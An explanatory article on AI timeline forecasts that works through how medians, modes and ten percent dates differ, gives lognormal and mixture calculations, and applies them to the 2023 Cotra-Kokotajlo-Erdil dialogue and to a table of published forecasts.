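# Median dates and early-arrival probabilities in disagreements over AI timelines

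## What is a forecaster saying when they give a date for transformative AI?

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach a stated level of ability or have a stated effect on the world. Most debates over AI safety and regulation centre on transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on the scale of an industrial revolution. Nobody knows when it will arrive, or whether it will, so a careful forecaster gives a probability distribution. She divides 100 percent among the possible arrival dates and, quite often, the possibility that it never arrives. When people ask for "her timeline", she gives them one date taken from that distribution.

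When a forecaster gives a single year for transformative AI, it is often unclear which point in their probability distribution they mean. Koby Lewis's 2026 note *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* discusses this for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly a system that matches people across the board. Lewis at first thought people meant the average of the distribution. The note's best guess is that most of them mean the median, the date by which arrival becomes more likely than not, since the forecasting sites Metaculus and Manifold and the research group Epoch AI all define their figures that way. A reader replied that they usually think of the mode, the single most likely year, and that this tends to make timelines look shorter. Two people with identical forecasts can therefore quote different years.

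### Reading dates off a forecast

The table below shows an invented forecast, made at the end of 2026. The middle column gives the chance of arrival in each calendar year, and the right-hand column gives the running total.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 4% | 4% |
| 2028 | 8% | 12% |
| 2029 | 18% | 30% |
| 2030 | 14% | 44% |
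| 2031 | 11% | 55% |
| 2032 | 9% | 64% |
| 2033 | 7% | 71% |
| 2034 | 6% | 77% |
| 2035 | 5% | 82% |
| 2036 | 4% | 86% |
| 2037 | 3% | 89% |
| 2038 | 3% | 92% |
| Never | 8% | |

Plotting the running total of the yearly chances gives the cumulative curve. It never falls, and it is steepest where the yearly chances are greatest. Many forecasters work with this curve from the start. For example, Coefficient Giving's *Report on Semi-Informative Priors*, a study of AI timelines for a large grantmaker, states its forecasts as "pr(AGI by year X)".

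Most of the useful dates are in the right-hand column. The ten percent date is the date by which the forecaster gives a 10 percent chance of arrival. Here it is 2028, when the total first passes 10. The total passes 50 in 2031, which is the median date, and 90 in 2038. The 80 percent interval runs from the ten percent date to the ninety percent date, here 2028 to 2038. Those years have a combined probability of 88 percent because the dates are given in whole years. With exact dates, the forecaster would give a 10 percent chance that arrival comes before the interval and a 10 percent chance that it comes after it or never.

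The modal year is 2029, which has the largest entry in the middle column, 18 percent. A forecaster who says that AI will "most likely" arrive in 2029 is describing her forecast accurately, even though she gives a 70 percent chance that it will not have arrived by the end of that year. Her median of 2031 is the year by which she thinks AI is about as likely as not to have arrived. She gives only an 11 percent chance that it will arrive in 2031 itself.

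### Why the mode comes before the median

Published forecasts tend to have the same shape as the invented one, with a steep climb to an early peak and then a long, thin tail to the right. Toby Ord, the Oxford philosopher who wrote *The Precipice*, reviews a number of them in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* and repeatedly finds this shape, stretched by different amounts. Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote the scenario *AI 2027*, puts the peak in 2028 and the median in 2030, with a 27 percent chance of arrival by 2028.

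Forecasts of arrival dates have a long right tail partly because the event cannot happen before today but can always happen later than expected. Forecasters also tend to be wrong by a multiple. If a forecaster thinks the remaining work will take ten years but suspects she is off by a factor of two, it might take five years or twenty, which is five years early or ten years late. Scott Alexander's *My AI Opinions*, on Astral Codex Ten, shows this pattern in its forecast of the gap between AGI and a far stronger system that could produce a century of technological progress in one year. He gives a 25 percent chance that the gap is under two years, 50 percent that it is under ten and 75 percent that it is under fifty, so each threshold is five times the one before.

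A third reason involves learning from failure. Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, described a method that treats past inputs to AI research (years, researcher-years, computing power) as trials that could have produced AGI but did not. The method starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which gives the next trial a 1/(*n* + 2) chance of success after *n* failures in a row. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1).

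Suppose there has been one trial a year and all seventy so far have failed. The chance of success next year is then 1 in 72, and it falls slightly with each further failure, because each one is evidence that the problem is hard. The most likely single year is therefore the next one, while the ten percent date is eight years away, the median is 71 years away and the ninety percent date is more than six centuries away. These dates are not realistic forecasts, because the rule ignores everything known about AI except the number of failures, and trials would add up much faster if they were counted by computing power instead of by years. The right skew, however, comes from the updating itself. Forecasters who use what they know about AI usually move the peak a few years later, because they think some steps remain, and keep the long tail of later dates.

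In group forecasts, some of the skew may also come from how the answers are combined. AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023) took three points from each of 2,778 researchers, fitted a gamma curve to each set of points and averaged the curves. A gamma distribution starts at zero and always has its longer tail on the right. The smooth slope in the survey's result therefore comes partly from AI Impacts' choice of curve, regardless of what respondents believed between and beyond their three points.

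### The mean, and the chance of never

Lewis expected people to use the mean, but it can't be computed for a forecast that puts some probability on "never". The mean is the sum of each year multiplied by its probability, and "never" is not a year. The invented forecast puts 92 percent on actual years, with a mean of early 2031, and 8 percent on "never". Replacing "never" with the year 3000 makes the overall mean about 2109, and replacing it with the year 1,000,000 makes it about 81,900. The median is 2031 in both cases.

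"Never" lies beyond any such stand-in, so the mean has no finite value. *What Do You Mean by a Two-Year AGI Timeline?* gives two ways to describe the result: either one places the probability at infinity, which makes the mean infinite, or one treats the arrival date as undefined in those cases, and then the mean is undefined too. It makes no difference how small the chance of never is. (Laplace's rule has the same trouble without any "never" at all. Under it success comes sooner or later with certainty, yet the slope to the right is so heavy that the mean is still infinite.)

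One solution is the conditional mean, the average over only the cases in which AI arrives. For the invented forecast, this is the early-2031 figure. But the conditional mean doesn't show how likely the excluded cases are. Someone who gave "never" 60 percent and spread the other 40 over the same years in the same proportions would report the same conditional mean, despite thinking that AI will probably never arrive. The median does take the chance of "never" into account, but there is no median date once that chance exceeds half. Lewis suggests that people say which measure they are using and mention any chance of "never" that is too large to ignore.

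A forecaster might put some probability on AGI never arriving because of an unrelated catastrophe or an indefinite ban on building it, both of which the note mentions. Some questions rule out such cases in advance. AI Impacts told its respondents to assume that scientific activity continues "without major negative disruption", so its published dates depend on that assumption. The gamma curves it fitted also all climb to 100 percent eventually, so its forecast gives no probability to AGI never arriving.

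### What has to arrive

A date also needs an event. Forecasters use several, and they differ in what they count as arrival:

- AGI has no agreed definition. Obsolete's *The Doomers Feel Undeterred*, a late-2025 article on AI safety advocates, explains it as technology that can do whatever humans can do, and better. On Astral Codex Ten it means AI intelligent enough to do 90 percent of knowledge work jobs. Ord mentions an article in *Nature* from February 2026 whose argument is that current systems already qualify.
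- Transformative AI is a threshold of effects. Ord's version is AI that could take over the world if it were misaligned (if, that is, its aims conflicted with human ones) and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.
- The automation of 99 percent of remote jobs asks for AI systems "able to replace 99% of current fully remote jobs". It leaves out all work that needs a body, and the word "current" pins it to jobs that already exist.
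- High-level machine intelligence is the term in the AI Impacts surveys for the point when "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Respondents were to "think feasibility, not adoption" and to ignore tasks, such as jury service, where being human is itself the qualification.
- Full automation of labour, from the same surveys, is the point when, for any occupation, machines could be built to carry it out better and more cheaply than human workers.

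These terms can still be useful even though their boundaries are vague. Ord compares AGI to a cloud on a mountain. Hikers cannot name the step at which they entered it, but it still made sense to rope up beforehand. Problems arise when people compare dates for different events.

On a natural reading, the last two definitions describe almost the same world, since a machine that beats people at every task should beat them at every occupation. AI Impacts put one question to some of its respondents and the other question to others. The median date was 2047 across the 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence and 2116 across the 774 answers about full automation of labour. The medians are 69 years apart, even though both groups were researchers from the same conferences and the most obvious difference between them was the wording of the question. So if one forecaster says 2047 and another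 says 2116, they may not disagree about AI, because they may be answering different questions.

People also disagree strongly about how long an AI ability will take to have its effects. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher known for her own timeline forecasts, argues in Planned Obsolescence's *Not all short timelines are created equal* that many people who worry little about AI catastrophe expect AGI very soon but expect it to transform the physical world very slowly. They give the same date for AGI as people who expect upheaval within months of it. She adds that people with the shortest forecasts, of one or two years, are disproportionately likely to have a mild version of AGI in mind.

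The author of the blog Astral Codex Ten gave AGI a 25 percent chance by 2027 and separately forecast how long AI would take to spread through the economy. A reader multiplied the probabilities from the two forecasts and got a 1 in 16 chance that AI will have replaced half of all knowledge work positions by 2030. That estimate is too low because it leaves out other routes to the same result, such as a slightly later AGI that spreads faster. Still, the date for AI that has replaced those jobs must be later than the date for AI that could do them, and how much later can't be worked out from the earlier date alone.

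A reader can safely infer only the order of a forecaster's dates for different thresholds. If one event cannot happen without another, its ten percent date, median and ninety percent date can be no earlier than the corresponding dates for the other. For example, a consistent forecaster cannot expect machines that beat people at every task before she expects machines that can do 99 percent of remote jobs. She has to forecast the number of years between the two separately.

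### The two camps

Writers on AI timelines often sort forecasters into a short-timeline camp, whose median dates are a few years away, and a long-timeline camp, whose medians are one or more decades away. Dario Amodei, head of Anthropic, is among the best-known members of the short-timeline camp. In January 2025 he called 2026 or 2027 the "most likely" time for AI smarter than almost all humans at almost everything, which is a mode rather than a median. Ord's example from the long-timeline camp is Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI, whose median for the full automation of remote work is 2045. People in the long-timeline camp do not necessarily think early arrival is improbable. In *Do confident short timelines make sense?*, for example, the writer Tsvi sets out to argue only that AGI "isn't extremely likely" within ten years.

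The meanings of "short" and "long" timelines have changed a great deal, as former OpenAI board member Helen Toner described in an April 2025 essay, *"Long" timelines to advanced AI have gotten crazy short*. Before ChatGPT's release in late 2022, by her account, people with "short timelines" argued that there was a real chance of extremely advanced AI within their lifetimes, perhaps in as little as 10 or 20 years, and that preparations should start at once because they might take decades. People with "long timelines" answered that nothing pointed to such systems in the next thirty years or so. Toner cites a 2016 post that took 8,500 words to defend a more than 10 percent chance of such AI by 2036.

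Other writing from those years fits her account. *Thoughts on short timelines* (late 2018) treats AGI within ten years as the short-timeline view and argues against it. In late 2025, Toner told Obsolete that most predictions had shortened from "many decades" to between a few years and twenty years. A forecaster who had kept the same median of 2036 since 2016 would have started in the short-timeline camp and would be in the long-timeline camp today.

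It is less certain how far the shift extends beyond people who work on AI. One commenter on a forum post that quotes the essay objected that long timelines had shortened among the tech circles Toner knows, and described a room of computational physicists who, when asked whether AI could soon replace them, laughed and answered "not in our lifetimes". The AI Impacts survey partly supports both sides. Its median date for high-level machine intelligence, 2047, is slightly later than Toner's twenty years, but the survey dates from October 2023, and the median had moved thirteen years earlier since the 2022 survey.

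Opinion has kept shifting since the essay. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes a period of scepticism about short timelines during 2025. In early 2026, it reports, many experts predicted an imminent intelligence explosion, a rapid loop in which AI improves AI. Schubert (2026), in *The tables have turned on AI sceptics*, admits to some conservative instincts about evidence but doubts that they still favour long timelines, as they might have done five or ten years earlier.

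## How can two forecasters share a ten percent date and differ by decades on the median?

Two people can each give transformative AI a 10 percent chance of arriving within three years but have medians of 6 and 25 years. This can happen because one of them is much less sure how long the wait will be. It can also happen because they agree on when it would arrive if today's approach is enough, but disagree on whether that approach is enough. The arithmetic is short in both cases, and a 2023 dialogue between three well-known forecasters includes enough numbers to apply it to their views.

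### Different spreads

The calculation needs a probability distribution for the waiting time, and the lognormal is convenient. A waiting time is lognormal if its logarithm follows a bell curve. The distribution has the long right tail described earlier, and the wait is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it.

Two numbers determine a lognormal curve. One is the median. The other is the spread, σ (sigma), which is the standard deviation of the logarithm. In a bell curve, 10 percent of the probability lies more than 1.2816 standard deviations below the middle. Counting dates in years from now, this gives:

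ten percent date = median × exp(−1.2816σ)

Suppose Forecaster A has a median of 6 years, Forecaster B has a median of 25, and both have a ten percent date of 3 years. Three years is half of A's median, so exp(−1.2816σ) = 1/2 and σ = ln 2 / 1.2816 ≈ 0.54. For B, three years is 3/25 of the median, so σ = ln(25/3) / 1.2816 ≈ 1.65.

A forecaster with spread σ gives about a two in three chance that the wait will be within a factor of exp(σ) of her median. That factor is 1.7 for A and 5.2 for B, so A gives about a two in three chance to a wait of between 3.5 and 10 years, while B gives the same chance to a wait of between 5 and 131 years.

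| Years from now | Forecaster A's chance of arrival by then | Forecaster B's chance of arrival by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | under 0.1% | 3% |
| 2 | 2% | 6% |
| 3 | 10% | 10% |
| 5 | 37% | 17% |
| 10 | 83% | 29% |
| 25 | over 99% | 50% |

A and B agree only about year 3. B gives the higher chance before then, even though her median is 19 years later, while A gives the higher chance afterward, and the gap reaches 54 percentage points by year 10. The year 1 figures mostly reflect the choice of curve, but any wide forecast that meets a narrow one at 10 percent will tend to give higher chances than it does at earlier dates.

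Each probability corresponds to a fixed number of standard deviations from the median. If you plot a forecaster's date for each probability on a logarithmic scale against that number, you get a straight line with slope σ. Two lines with different slopes meet at one point, so the curves can cross only once.

B's most likely year is also earlier than A's. Hers is the second year from now, at just under 4 percent, and A's is the fifth, at 14 percent. If they quoted their most likely years instead of their medians, B would seem to have the shorter timeline.

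If B had A's spread, her ten percent date would be 12.5 years away, half of her median. So a shared ten percent date implies a shared median only if the spreads are the same. B's forecast is very wide, with a ninety percent date about 208 years away, but one of the forecasters in the 2023 dialogue gave a forecast at least as wide.

### Doubt about whether the present path is enough

Some forecasters have a fairly definite story in which AI arrives soon, plus a worry that the story is wrong. For example, someone might think that larger versions of today's models, with some further improvements, will probably be enough for transformative AI, but that they might also run into an obstacle nobody knows how to get past. Her forecast is then a mixture of two forecasts:

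F(t) = w·G(t) + (1 − w)·H(t)

F(t) is the forecaster's overall probability that AI has arrived by year t, and w is her probability that the present path is enough. G(t) is the probability of arrival by year t if the present path is enough, and H(t) is the probability if it is not.

Suppose G has a median of 8 years, H has a median of 60, and both are lognormal with a spread of 0.6. Five people who agree on all of this, and who disagree only about w, would give these dates:

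| Probability that the present path is enough (w) | Ten percent date | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 4.1 years | 10 years |
| 0.60 | 4.5 years | 14 years |
| 0.50 | 4.8 years | 22 years |
| 0.45 | 5.1 years | 28 years |
| 0.30 | 6.2 years | 43 years |

Lowering w from 0.60 to 0.45 doubles the median from 14 years to 28 but delays the ten percent date by only about seven months. At early dates H contributes almost nothing, so F(t) is close to w·G(t), and cutting w by a quarter cuts early probabilities by about a quarter. The chance of arrival by year 5, for example, falls from 13 percent to 10. G is rising steeply at that point, so F makes up the difference within a few more months.

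The median moves so far because the overall curve is nearly flat in the middle. Most of the probability in G falls before year 15, and most of the probability in H falls after year 30. With w at 0.50, the chance of arrival rises only from 43 percent to 56 percent between those years. The curve crosses 50 percent on this flat stretch, so a small change in its height moves the crossing point a long way.

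This change takes only weak evidence. A forecaster who moves from 0.60 to 0.45 goes from odds of 3 to 2 that the present path is enough to odds of 9 to 11. To justify that, she needs to see something 1.8 times as likely if the path falls short as if it is enough. A disappointing model release might be sufficient. Two reasonable people could easily differ by this much, and their medians would then be 14 years apart.

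The two forecasters can share a ten percent date only if both take the present path fairly seriously. If w is 0.15, the ten percent date is about 10 years away. If w is below 0.10, the date depends on H and is decades away. So people who think the present path is very unlikely to work will disagree with the short-timeline camp about early dates as well as medians.

Matthew Barnett described something similar in his own forecast on a podcast with Erdil, when both worked at Epoch AI. His median for AI good enough to make the economy grow by 30 percent a year was 10 to 15 years away, or even sooner. His median for the growth itself was around 20 years or slightly more, because he was only 70 to 80 percent sure that such AI would cause it. He called the later median "almost maybe misleading". If we take 75 percent and assume that growth follows quickly or not at all, his median for growth is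 the date by which he thinks the AI has a 67 percent chance of having arrived. His ten percent date for growth is the date by which that chance is 13 percent, which is hardly any later than his ten percent date for the AI.

### The 2023 dialogue

*AI Timelines* (November 2023) is a three-hour written discussion between Ajeya Cotra, Daniel Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, moderated by Oliver Habryka. The main question was when AI would be able to replace 99 percent of current fully remote jobs. Kokotajlo, who then worked at OpenAI, had a median of 4 years away, Cotra 13 and Erdil 40, so each median was about three times the one before.

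Cotra and Kokotajlo both started from a compute-based model, which estimates how much computing power it would take to train a sufficiently capable AI and when developers will have that much. The model treats better algorithms as reducing the amount needed. Erdil gave a 50 percent chance that in thirty years he would think a model of this kind had captured all or most of what mattered. If he were sure of the model, he said, he would probably agree with Cotra about remote jobs. If it was wrong in an important way, his timelines became much longer, because he saw no other clear path to AGI.

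This is a mixture with w = 0.50 and Cotra's forecast as G. If Erdil's other scenario adds nothing in the early years, his chance of arrival by any early date is half of hers, and his ten percent date is her twenty percent date. Cotra gave about a 25 percent chance that, within three to four years, AI could replace 99 percent of remote jobs. She gave a 20 percent chance on the looser question of whether AGI would arrive by 2027. Erdil's ten percent date should therefore have been around 2027, more than three decades before his median.

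He answered the 2027 question with 6 percent, while half of Cotra's figure would be 10 percent. He had only said that his forecast would "more or less" agree with hers if the model held, and they were all giving numbers on the spot. His real ten percent date was probably a few years after 2027.

Erdil's spread gives a second estimate of his ten percent date. He gave a one in three chance that the wait would be longer than 75 years and a one in five chance that it would be longer than 175. With a median 40 years from 2023, the first figure implies a lognormal spread of about 1.46 and the second about 1.75, on either side of Forecaster B's 1.65. If the lower half of his forecast was as stretched as the upper half, his ten percent date was 4 to 6 years away, between 2028 and 2030. Habryka warned that the three forecasts were rough and especially unreliable at both ends, so a difference of a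 year or two between the estimates doesn't mean much.

Erdil's numbers also indicate how long a wait he expected if the compute-based model failed. Cotra gave a 15 percent chance to a world at least as slow as Erdil's median one. If we read this as a 15 percent chance of a wait longer than 40 years, her chance of a wait longer than 75 years is at most 15 percent. Erdil gave a wait that long a one in three chance overall, so he must have thought it more likely than not if the model failed.

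The three forecasters had different ten percent dates, but those dates were much closer together than their medians. Kokotajlo gave a 50 percent chance of AGI by 2027, Cotra 20 percent and Erdil 6 percent, so they disagreed substantially about the near future. Kokotajlo's ten percent date could not have been earlier than the dialogue. If Erdil's was no later than 2030, their ten percent dates were at most about six years apart, while their medians were 36 years apart.

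### What the three disagreed about

Much of the argument between Erdil and Cotra was about how much weight the compute-based model deserved. Cotra thought 50 percent was too low, because the idea that more computing power leads to more capable AI covers many routes, from agents built out of language models to simulating evolution. She also thought the idea had a good record, and mentioned Hans Moravec, a roboticist who used it to predict the course of AI. Erdil said he understood second-hand that Moravec had predicted in 1988 that AI comparable to the human brain would arrive by about 2010. He wasn't impressed, because if it arrived at Cotra's median of about 2037, the wait would be more than twice as long as Moravec expected.

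Erdil stayed near 50 percent mainly because he might be missing something he couldn't name. As an example, he said he had once accepted an argument that put an upper limit on the computing power needed for AGI by estimating how much evolution had used. He later noticed that the argument ignored a selection effect, because anyone who can ask the question must live on a planet where evolution produced intelligence. The correction turned out not to matter, but he had missed the problem when he first judged the argument. He said he saw no reason to trust his own reasoning as much as the other two seemed to trust theirs.

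Kokotajlo asked Erdil why, if AI systems were going to improve through ordinary engineering after 2030, it would take another 30 years rather than 300 or 3. Erdil answered that he was essentially giving the betting odds he would intuitively accept, and that his median world was not especially representative of what he thought could happen. The part of his forecast that put his median in the 2060s therefore had the least detailed argument behind it. His early probabilities came mostly from a model he shared with the others.

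In the podcast, he had since shortened his median for the remote-work date to about 30 years away, mainly because AI companies' revenue had grown faster than he expected. *The case for multi-decade AI timelines* (Erdil, 2025) put it about 20 years away, the 2045 median mentioned earlier. His median had halved in less than eighteen months, and a modest increase in w could produce a change that large in a mixture like the one above.

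Cotra and Kokotajlo disagreed about the nearer term. In 2023, AI companies could still train much larger models just by spending more on chips already available. The participants called this temporary room for growth a compute overhang. Within a few years, further growth would require new chip factories and data centres, and progress would probably slow. Kokotajlo thought transformative AI would more likely than not arrive before the overhang ran out, while Cotra gave it a 25 percent chance of arriving in the next three to four years.

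A forecaster's median falls inside the overhang period only if she gives arrival in that period more than a 50 percent chance. Kokotajlo was above that line and Cotra was below it, so his median was 4 years away and hers fell in the slower years that followed. Habryka said during the dialogue that this might make the two of them look further apart on a graph than they were. Cotra said that the difference between 25 and 50 percent was "literally one bit of evidence", and that it was hard to argue about something so small. The difference is somewhat more than one bit, because one bit doubles the odds and going from 25 to 50 percent triples them, from 1 to 3 to even.

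Kokotajlo's estimate of the computing power needed to train a sufficiently capable AI was a few factors of ten lower than Cotra's. He put less weight on comparisons with the human brain. He also thought developers could train an AI mostly on short tasks and a little on long ones, whereas Cotra's original model had given more weight to training on long tasks, which takes much more computing power.

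By 2023 Cotra had come to agree with much of this, but she expected that current models would need more scale and more tinkering because of two weaknesses. They were much worse than people at learning a new skill from a few examples, and they behaved erratically when given strange or hostile inputs. She compared them to self-driving cars, whose vision systems had seemed nearly good enough five to ten years earlier and then needed much more work to handle rare cases. Kokotajlo replied that AI agents didn't need to avoid mistakes as long as they could notice them and recover. He thought he and Cotra agreed "qualitatively" and disagreed "quantitatively", and she said this was basically right.

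Cotra and Kokotajlo had both expected useful AI products to appear sooner than they did. Cotra took this as a reason to expect delays in general. Kokotajlo thought the delays came mostly from fitting products to customers, and that AI companies would use AI engineers in their own research well before the rest of the economy did. He estimated that his team at OpenAI could go about ten times faster with an AI that did a remote engineer's job. Cotra thought a system that looked like an engineer would at first give much less than a tenfold speed-up, and that the full effect would come only after companies had reorganised their work around it. Erdil thought even doubling the speed of AI research would be a very large step.

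Cotra also pointed out that over only four years, doubt about any of these questions mostly pushes the forecast later. Asked why the same didn't apply to twenty years, she said that thinking it did was not an insane view, but that many more large, difficult, society-wide changes have happened over twenty years than over four.

The disagreement that bears most directly on the spread of a forecast was about Hofstadter's law, the joke that everything takes longer than you expect, even when you allow for Hofstadter's law. Kokotajlo allowed for it by adding about three years, and Erdil by multiplying. For a date 3 years away, adding three years and doubling both give 6 years. For a median 25 years away, adding three years gives 28 and doubling gives 50. So two people can correct for the same human tendency and agree about the near future while disagreeing by decades about the median.

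Kokotajlo argued for adding because people underestimate how long things take when they imagine a series of steps, but not when they extend a trend. Nobody halves the slope of a steady trend in computer chips to allow for delays. He thought the shorter scenarios depended on imagined steps, and he had already doubled those. He could easily picture AGI in 2025, two years away, so he gave 2027 as his median. But he found it very implausible that he should add something like 15 years. Erdil said he would adjust a forecast about anything by multiplying, unless he had a strong reason specific to the subject to add.

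Erdil's argument for a long wait was about transfer, the ability to use what one has learned in a very different setting. Human brains evolved for life on the savannah, yet they can also run companies. Erdil expected the AI systems of the early 2030s to be very good at some things, with strange gaps elsewhere, and to lose track of long tasks. In his median scenario, AI would be valuable without transforming the economy. Developers would reach the limits of the chip supply in five to ten years, and leading AI companies might be earning around $30 billion a year in ten years.

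Cotra also doubted that AI would soon have humanlike transfer, but she didn't think it was necessary. She thought developers could train a system directly on AI research, and it would be good at that work the way a grizzly bear is good at catching salmon. Such a system might speed up AI research enormously and still be poor at learning unrelated things. She agreed this might leave many awkward gaps, which was why she found Erdil's world plausible. Erdil said he would move substantially towards her view if an AI trained on some kinds of video game could become decent at an entirely new kind after about an hour of play.

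They also treated unknown causes of delay differently. Kokotajlo assumed that governments and companies would not slow AI down by more than a year, although he hoped they would. Cotra included regulation and caution about bad publicity in a long tail of reasons why things might be slow. Erdil gave little weight to any one cause of delay and more to the possibility that he was overlooking several. Each of these approaches affects the late part of a forecast much more than the early part.

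In the Forethought essay, Ord points out that the three forecasts overlap a great deal despite their different medians, and suggests that combining them in a mixture is reasonable. An equally weighted mixture gives about a 25 percent chance of AGI by 2027. The mixture reaches ten percent no later than the date when Kokotajlo's forecast reaches 30 percent, because his forecast has a third of the weight and so contributes 10 points by itself. This holds however late the other two forecasts are, but the mixture's median depends heavily on them.

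Someone who defers to other people's forecasts makes the same kind of mixture. One commenter on the Forethought essay said that deferring to others had widened their forecast a bit, with a later median and a higher chance of very short timelines, though they thought the overall difference was small.

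## Do published forecasts agree more on early dates than on medians?

Published forecasts differ by far fewer calendar years on their ten percent dates than on their medians. Most of that extra agreement disappears if you compare how long each forecaster expects to wait. The forecasts are also hard to compare fairly, because forecasters choose different thresholds, publish in different years and often give no ten percent date.

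### The forecasts side by side

Kokotajlo now forecasts with Eli Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, the group that published *AI 2027*. Their threshold for AGI is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, or "top-expert AI" for short. They also forecast an earlier milestone, the automated coder. An AI company has one when it would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.

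Ord's March 2026 essay shows Kokotajlo's whole distribution for top-expert AI. Its 10th percentile is 2027, its mode 2028, its median 2030 and its 90th percentile some time after 2050. Ord also divides the distribution by US presidential term, with 28 percent in the current term, 35 percent in the next, 13 percent in the one after that and 24 percent in later terms. Ord's own forecast, for transformative AI, has a similar shape but is wider, with a median of 2038 and an 80 percent interval from 3 to 100 years away.

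The AI Futures Project's medians have moved earlier during 2026. *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (Lifland and Kokotajlo, 2026) gave January medians for top-expert AI of December 2030 for Kokotajlo and January 2035 for Lifland. In April, the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved both about a year and a half earlier, to roughly mid-2029 and mid-2033. It put Kokotajlo's median for the automated coder at mid-2028 and Lifland's at mid-2030.

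In its next update, the AI Futures Project again reported slightly earlier dates and added a forecast by Brendan Halstead. He gives the automated coder a 60 percent chance by January 2030 and an 80 percent chance by January 2035. With his settings, the project's model had produced 70 percent and nearly 90 percent, but he lowered both because they seemed too confident. All of the project's forecasts now assume that AI advances as fast as is technically feasible, without governments or companies slowing it down.

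*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, 2025) reports the 2023 AI Impacts survey, in which the median dates were 2047 for every task and 2116 for every occupation. The ten percent dates were 2027 and 2037. AI Impacts ran the next survey in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. The median dates from its 1,580 respondents were 2042 for every task and 2098 for every occupation, according to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian financial news site Portfolio.

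For *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), the Forecasting Research Institute asked a panel in April and May whether, before 2100, more than half of the panel would agree that AGI exists. It defined AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90 percent of their non-physical tasks and at no more than five times the cost of human labour. The median expert gave this an 80 percent chance. Assuming it happens, the experts' 25 percent date was 2039, their median 2050 and their 75 percent date 2065. The median for superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests, was 2047.

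A July 2026 list of AGI questions on Metaculus showed August 2028 for "weakly general AI" and October 2032 for the "first general AI system".

For historical context, the table also includes Cotra's 2020 report for Open Philanthropy, which estimated when someone could afford to train transformative AI, and a 2021 estimate by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of Open Philanthropy. Lifland and Kokotajlo quote Karnofsky as giving transformative AI "more than a 10% chance" by 2036, about 50 percent by 2060 and about two thirds by 2100. Lifland held roughly the same view at the time.

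In the table, a dash marks a missing figure and "est." marks a calculation from published figures.

| Forecaster | Date of forecast | Threshold | Ten percent date | Median date | Ninety percent date |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo, as shown by Ord | March 2026 | Top-expert AI | 2027 | 2030 | after 2050 |
| Lifland | January 2026 | Top-expert AI | 2028 or earlier (est.) | January 2035 | 2165 or earlier (est.) |
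| Ord | March 2026 | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2038 | about 2126 |
| Kokotajlo | April 2026 | Automated coder | – | mid-2028 | – |
| Lifland | April 2026 | Automated coder | – | mid-2030 | – |
| Halstead | Second half of 2026 | Automated coder | – | before 2030 (est.) | after January 2035 (est.) |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Every task | 2027 | 2047 | – |
| 2,778 AI researchers | October 2023 | Every occupation | 2037 | 2116 | – |
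| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Every task | – | 2042 | – |
| 1,580 AI researchers | December 2024 | Every occupation | – | 2098 | – |
| Forecasting Research Institute experts | April–May 2026 | Panel agrees that AGI exists | about 2034 (est.) | about 2057 (est.) | after 2100, if ever (est.) |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "Weakly general AI" | – | August 2028 | – |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | "First general AI system" | – | October 2032 | – |
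| *History:* Cotra | 2020 | Affordable to train transformative AI | about 2032 | about 2050 | – |
| *History:* Karnofsky | 2021 | Transformative AI | before 2036 | about 2060 | after 2100 (est.) |

Lifland's 10% and 90% dates are for superintelligence, AI that is vastly better than any human. They are 2028 and 2165, according to a forum commenter's summary of the January 2026 figures. Superintelligence can't arrive before top-expert AI, so his 10% and 90% dates for top-expert AI can be no later than these.

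The Forecasting Research Institute's dates needed adjusting because they apply only if the panel agrees before 2100. With an 80 percent chance of that, the 25 percent date of 2039 becomes a 20 percent date overall, and the median of 2050 becomes a 40 percent date. The overall median is then about 2057. The overall ten percent date is about 2034 if the early part of the forecast has a lognormal shape. Both dates are rough because each published figure is the median answer to a separate question.

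### The shared date of 2027

Kokotajlo and the researchers in the 2023 survey both have a ten percent date of 2027, but their medians are 17 years apart, at 2030 and 2047. This looks like a real case of the pattern in the previous section, but the comparison has three problems.

The thresholds are different. Kokotajlo's covers cognitive work only, while the researchers' covers every task, including physical ones such as folding laundry. If the researchers had forecast cognitive work alone, they would probably have given earlier dates. That would bring their median closer to his, but it might also move their ten percent date to before 2027. (The adjustment isn't certain, because matching top experts is in some ways a higher bar than beating human workers.)

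The forecasts also come from different times. The researchers answered in October 2023, when 2027 was about four years away, and Kokotajlo gave his forecast in early 2026, when it was about one year away. In the November 2023 dialogue, his median for AI that could do 99 percent of remote jobs was 2027. So in late 2023, the researchers' 10 percent date was Kokotajlo's median. The 10 percent dates match in the table only because his forecast has since moved later.

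In the next survey, the researchers' median in December 2024 was 2042, 18 years away. If their ten percent date was still about a sixth of the way to their median, as in 2023, it was three years away, at the end of 2027. Kokotajlo's median in January 2025 was still 2027.

A forecast also changes as years pass without the event. If the researchers' 2023 forecast was a lognormal curve through their two published dates, it gave about a 4.5 percent chance that AI would beat people at every task by early 2026. If they then learned only that this hadn't happened, their chance of arrival by 2027 would fall from 10 percent to just under 6. Their ten percent date would move to about 2029 and their median to about 2049.

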